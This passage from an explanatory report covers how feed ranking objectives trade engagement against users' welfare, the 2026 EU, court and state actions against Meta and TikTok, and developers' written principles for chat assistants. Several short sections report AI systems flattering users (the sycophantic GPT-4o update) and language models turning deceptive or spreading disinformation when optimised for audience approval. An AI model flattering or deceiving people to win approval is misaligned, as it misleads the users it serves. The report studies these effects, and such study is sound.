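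A dispatcher still makes the final choice from the software's top 12 suggestions, and sees how each group ranked them. Participants welcomed this because a dispatcher may know things the software doesn't, such as which organisation makes peach pies. It also lets the charity overrule the vote, although displaying the rankings makes this easier to notice.

### Written principles for chat assistants

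A chat assistant can work from principles written in plain language. Some developers publish the principles they use, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that its assistant, Claude, should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives. Claude should not hold people's attention the way media built for engagement do. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it, but should also care whether they have other people to turn to.

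In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its assistants not to flatter users or pursue the company's revenue as a goal in itself. In October 2025 it added that assistants should not encourage isolation or emotional dependence on them. Both companies put users' considered wishes above their immediate reactions, at least in their written guidelines.

Developers can use such a text in training in several ways. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model writes a reply, criticises it in the light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten replies. The model then compares pairs of replies according to the principles, and developers use these comparisons in place of some human ratings to train a reward model. OpenAI has also trained models to recall the relevant parts of its written policies and reason about them before answering.

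The effect can be large. In the earlier example, training with a penalty of 0.2 raised the share of replies that agreed with a mistaken user from 30 to 76 per cent. If comparisons based on a principle against flattery reversed the raters' 60:40 preference, the same training would instead reduce it to about 5 per cent.

But other parts of the training can work against the principles. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company added thumbs-up ratings to its rewards and released the flattering update to GPT-4o.

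Companies write most of these principles themselves, but they have sometimes asked the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an assistant and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers favoured statements that different groups of voters all supported, much as a bridging feed does. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

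Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic added a principle about disability, drawn from the exercise, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024, but did not adopt the public's version as a whole.

OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge its assistants' replies. It reported in August 2025 that they mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed some passages where they disagreed. A survey of this size can show that a rule is unpopular, but the participants were a tiny, self-selected fraction of hundreds of millions of users, and may have included few people from small groups with unusual needs.

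A written specification can protect people outside the conversation, which a personal feed setting can't do. Under Claude's constitution, for instance, Claude is meant to weigh harm to third parties as well as the user's wishes. But in both exercises the company set the questions, decided which answers to act on and kept the power to rewrite the text. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, the votes came from the participants' own models. The public has more influence over a chat assistant after the text is published, because anyone can then compare the assistant's replies with what its developer promised.

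## Why companies keep the old objectives, and what law is changing

Most large feeds belong to companies that sell advertising, so they have to weigh any new objective against the income from the old one. These companies depend on users viewing or clicking on as many ads as possible, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, and that requires content that keeps people on the platform. In 2026 juries, state governments and the European Commission all tried to impose costs on companies for how their feeds hold people's attention.

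### How a minute becomes money

For each user, advertising revenue is roughly:

revenue = minutes of use × ads per minute × price per ad

Suppose a user spends 30 minutes a day on an app and sees one ad a minute, and advertisers pay one cent per ad. That user brings in 30 cents a day, or about $110 a year. A new ranking that reduced time on the app by 3 per cent would cost the company about $3.30 per user each year, or $330 million across 100 million users. The benefit to users, however large, would not appear in the company's accounts unless it brought them back more often.

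The company could recover the money by showing about 3 per cent more ads per minute. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, treats the number of ads as the "price" of a platform's service, charged in attention. Showing more ads, like raising any other price, may drive some users away. The example also overstates the loss if advertisers pay more when there are fewer ads to buy.

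Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one in 2016, and Stocktonia, a local news site, reports that this helped increase its parent company's advertising revenue by 57 per cent that year. But that figure covers the whole company, which was also gaining users and selling more ads on Facebook, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

Companies also keep the old objective because the gains from changing it can come later than the losses. Suppose a change reduces use by 1 per cent for six months and then, as people come to trust the feed, raises it by 1 per cent. The company breaks even after a year and gains from then on. A two-week A/B test would show only the fall, and a team whose bonus depended on engagement in the first six months would lose money by launching the change. Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the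 company's culture was obsessed with increasing user numbers, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denied the allegations in that case.

### What hiding toxic posts does to use

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether a less hostile feed would cost a platform money. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube, who installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid toxic (rude, disrespectful or hostile) content for six weeks.

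People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. What they wrote also became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxicity makes people curious and that engagement and welfare don't always rise and fall together. For example, someone may open a hostile thread out of curiosity without being glad to have read it.

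This experiment suggests that if a company tests two versions of a feed and keeps the one that shows more ads, it would tend to keep the more toxic version, even if it doesn't want hostility.

The size of the trade-off over a longer period is less certain. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving hostile posts down slightly increased the time people spent on X. Part of the difference may be that people who keep scrolling can still reach a post that was moved down, but not one that was hidden. Six weeks may also be too short for users to fully adjust. Because participants wrote less toxic posts, a platform that made the change for everyone would also change the posts available to its users, and a study that hides posts from a few hundred people can't measure that effect.

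### The problem of going first

Companies also worry that holding back will help their rivals. Meta writes in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that when teenagers are restricted on one app, "they simply move to another".

Suppose teenagers spend an hour a day on each of two apps. If one app sets a limit of 40 minutes and 15 of the lost 20 minutes go to the other app, total use falls by only five minutes, and the other company gets 25% more of their time. If both apps set the limit, total use falls by 40 minutes and neither company gains on the other. Meta has an interest in this argument, since it excuses Meta's past delay and supports a rule that would impose the same costs on TikTok and YouTube. But the argument could still be right, and it would explain why a company might accept a rule for everyone that it would never adopt alone.

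Competition can also affect what automated systems write. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings. The table shows the increases they report.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Sales +6.3% | Deceptive marketing +14.0% |
| Election campaigns | Vote share +4.9% | Disinformation +22.3%, populist rhetoric +12.5% |
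| Social media posts | Engagement +7.5% | Disinformation +188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour +16.3% |

This happened even when the researchers explicitly told the models to stay truthful. The largest figure, a rise of 188.6 per cent, could mislead because it is a relative increase, which would take a rate of 2 per cent only to about 6 per cent. Populist rhetoric is also a questionable sign of misalignment, because honest politicians use it too.

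The audiences were simulated, so the results don't show what real customers or voters would reward. The drift can also happen without competition. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, training a single assistant on simulated users' approval was enough to make it deceptive. Competition gives companies a commercial reason to train a model this way, and to keep doing so after they notice the side effects.

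### Advertising reaches chat assistants

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began in February with American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The ads are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic announced in February that Claude would remain ad-free, arguing that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximise engagement.

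Separating ads from answers deals with the risk that an assistant will recommend whatever a sponsor is selling, but the company's income still depends on use, because every extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. Under a subscription, income depends less on use. The company wants the customer to renew, but each extra message from someone who has already paid adds to its computing costs.

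OpenAI's promise about time spent addresses this second risk. But outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps it, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it weights its reward signals. OpenAI employees have said that even before ChatGPT carried ads, daily return visits were a factor when the company chose the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### When value and revenue agree

One counterargument is that a company that serves people badly will eventually lose them. Long tests at YouTube and Facebook support this, since quality measures eventually benefited both companies. Advertisers also dislike appearing beside hostile posts. On this view, much of the problem is impatience, which a company could fix by running longer tests and rewarding staff for the results.

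That is probably true of clickbait and other content that disappoints the people who see it. It is less true when people can't easily leave, as with the students who kept using TikTok even though they would have paid for everyone to quit. Children may not recognise that a product is bad for them, and harm to people who don't use the product never lowers retention. Even a well-run longer test would miss these cases, and law has the most to add there.

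### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of its duties concern ranking:

- Platforms must explain in their terms the main factors that determine what they recommend, and why some count for more than others.
- The largest ones must assess the risks their services create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and consider how their recommender systems contribute.
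- They must take reasonable measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender.
- They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

The duty to explain doesn't cover numerical weights, so outsiders learned more about X's formula from what it published in August 2026 than they would have from a description in words.

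On 6 February 2026 the Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, published preliminary findings that TikTok's design violated the Act. Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (2026) lists the features the Commission identified: infinite scroll, autoplay, persistent notifications and a highly personalised recommender. The Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new content could put them into "autopilot mode". According to IBTimes UK's *Brussels Moves to Force Meta and TikTok to Redesign 'Addictive' Apps*, it also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night.

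The European Commission thought TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. It found that Meta had not properly assessed how autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations affect users' well-being. Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked the company's steps to protect teenagers, including accounts with automatic restrictions.

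A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company can inspect the evidence and respond, and the Commission may then drop the case, accept promises of change, or decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. The Commission's first fine under the Act, against X in December 2025, was far smaller and concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data rather than ranking.

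On 6 November 2026, the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, saying the recommendation algorithm risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

### The Los Angeles verdict and the word "addiction"

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The plaintiff's lawyers in a Los Angeles case therefore challenged the design of Instagram and YouTube. The jury found for her on 25 March 2026, after a seven-week trial.

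The jury found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, had known the design was dangerous, had failed to warn of the risks and had caused the plaintiff substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Associated Press, 2026) reported Meta's appeal in July, and Google had also said it would appeal.

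Both companies reject the verdict. Meta said teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app. Google said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. According to Fox 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026), the defence also questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid, and suggested that alleged abuse by the plaintiff's parents had caused her difficulties.

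Some of this dispute is about words, which is why Mosseri prefers "problematic use". Isola acknowledges that "addictive design" has no precise definition. She uses it for a whole service built to keep people interacting, where, as with a slot machine, they never know whether the next item will be rewarding. She regards addiction as one possible result, and excessive or compulsive use short of addiction as another.

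A feed can be misaligned without making anyone ill, and Allcott and colleagues estimated unwanted use without diagnosing anyone. But whether unwanted use is called a disorder matters legally. A government that restricts a product because it causes a disorder needs evidence of the disorder, and a plaintiff who claims damages has to show that the product injured her.

The jury answered that question only for one woman, and an appeal court could still overturn its verdict. The verdict doesn't show how many other users the design has harmed, but it could guide settlements in the more than 1,500 similar cases.

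### The states' trial and the bargain that ended it

On 18 August 2026 a second trial opened in Oakland, California. Four states, representing a larger group, alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hidden the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. Eight days later Meta settled with more than 50 states and territories, and the judge approved the settlement within hours. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether the states' allegations were true.

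Meta will pay the states $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar limits and payments. Reports of $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). NPR gives Meta's latest quarterly profit as around $16 billion. If profits continue at that rate, even the full $17 billion would take only about 3 per cent of them each year.

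Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also mute notifications during school hours and hide the number of likes by default. If Meta's rivals join, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours.

These restrictions apply unless a parent acts, and that default matters more than their exact length. The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* reports that, according to an internal Meta document shown at the Los Angeles trial, 1.1 per cent of teenagers used the company's existing voluntary daily limit.

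The settlement's terms on ranking are milder. Meta must offer teenagers a non-personalised feed, and parents can require it. The engagement-ranked feed remains the default, and Meta can keep infinite scroll, according to Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data and can report concerns to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen, who found the weights in Twitter's 2023 code, said the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If he is right, parents and outside researchers are unlikely to see the data.

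The conditional payment addresses the problem of going first by giving the states a financial reason to impose on TikTok and YouTube the limits that Meta has accepted. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls it a bounty that a company pays state officials to impose specific rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. Teenagers may need a common rule, but Meta negotiated the terms of this one before it reached the other companies.

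TikTok settled with Alabama a month later on similar terms. It will pay $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Alabama's announcement lists "a default non-personalized feed for teen users", according to Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026). This could mean that teenagers will see a non-personalized feed unless they change it, which would be a much larger change to ranking than Meta accepted. It could also mean, as in Meta's settlement, that teenagers may choose to make such a feed their default.

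### Laws on feeds for minors

California regulated feeds more directly in 2024, with a law that requires a parent's consent before a platform can show a minor an "addictive feed". The term covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as search results. A feed of the newest posts from accounts the minor follows does not require consent. New York passed a similar law the same year and left the detailed rules to its attorney general.

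The companies' main defence against such laws is the constitutional protection of free speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but left open whether the same applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. The more a feed merely predicts clicks and replies, the harder it is for a company to describe the feed as its own speech. The company has a stronger case when it points to the weights it gives those predictions, because someone chose them.

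A federal appeals court ruled that a challenge to how California's restrictions apply to a company's feeds requires that company's participation. Meta therefore sued the state's attorney general in its own name in November 2025 (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025).

Other governments have focused on who can use the platforms. Since December 2025 Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms. France and Greece plan limits for under-15s, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a draft EU law for the autumn of 2026. An age limit changes who sees a feed but not how it ranks posts for everyone else. In 2024 an Australian parliamentary committee came closer to addressing what feeds are designed to optimize when it recommended that platforms let users of any age alter, reset or turn off their personal recommendations.

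### What each remedy would change in the ranking

The remedies differ in whether they affect a feed's predictions about the user, its weights or neither.

| Remedy | Predictions about the user | Weights | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles damages | Unchanged | Unchanged | Nobody, unless the company redesigns its product to avoid more lawsuits |
| Two-hour limit and night block | Unchanged | Unchanged | American teenagers whose parents don't lift them |
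| Meta's non-personalised feed | Removed | Irrelevant if the feed is chronological | Teenagers who choose it, or whose parents require it |
| EU feed without profiling | Removed | Can stay | Users who choose it |
| California's law on minors' feeds | Removed | Can stay | Minors without a parent's consent |
| EU demand to adapt the recommender | Could change | Could change | Potentially every user in the EU |

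A platform can stop using personal data and still rank posts by engagement. Suppose it stops predicting what each user will do and ranks posts by what users do on average, with X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. A provocative post that 4 per cent of people like and 3 per cent reply to scores 0.17. A useful post that 20 per cent like and 1 per cent reply to scores 0.15. The provocative post ranks higher, even though the platform has used no information about the person reading. A chronological feed avoids this problem because it orders posts by time.

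A daily time limit reduces the reward for compulsive content only among people who would otherwise exceed it. Once a teenager reaches a two-hour limit, a more compulsive feed can't gain any more of their time that day. Instagram's internal milestone for 2026 was an average of 46 minutes a day across its users, so a two-hour limit probably leaves Instagram's incentive to make its feed compulsive unchanged for many teenagers. A one-hour limit would affect many more of them.

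Only the Commission's demand that a platform adapt its recommender could change the ranking weights for users of every age, including those who never open a settings page. The company would have to achieve a specified result but could choose the method. TikTok, for example, could respond to the concern about minors at night by lowering the score of videos that tend to keep them watching after midnight, or by rejecting any new ranking that increases their night-time use. Either would give its engineers a reason to care about something other than total viewing. But minutes watched after midnight would be another proxy, and it would miss teenagers who watch just as compulsively in the afternoon.
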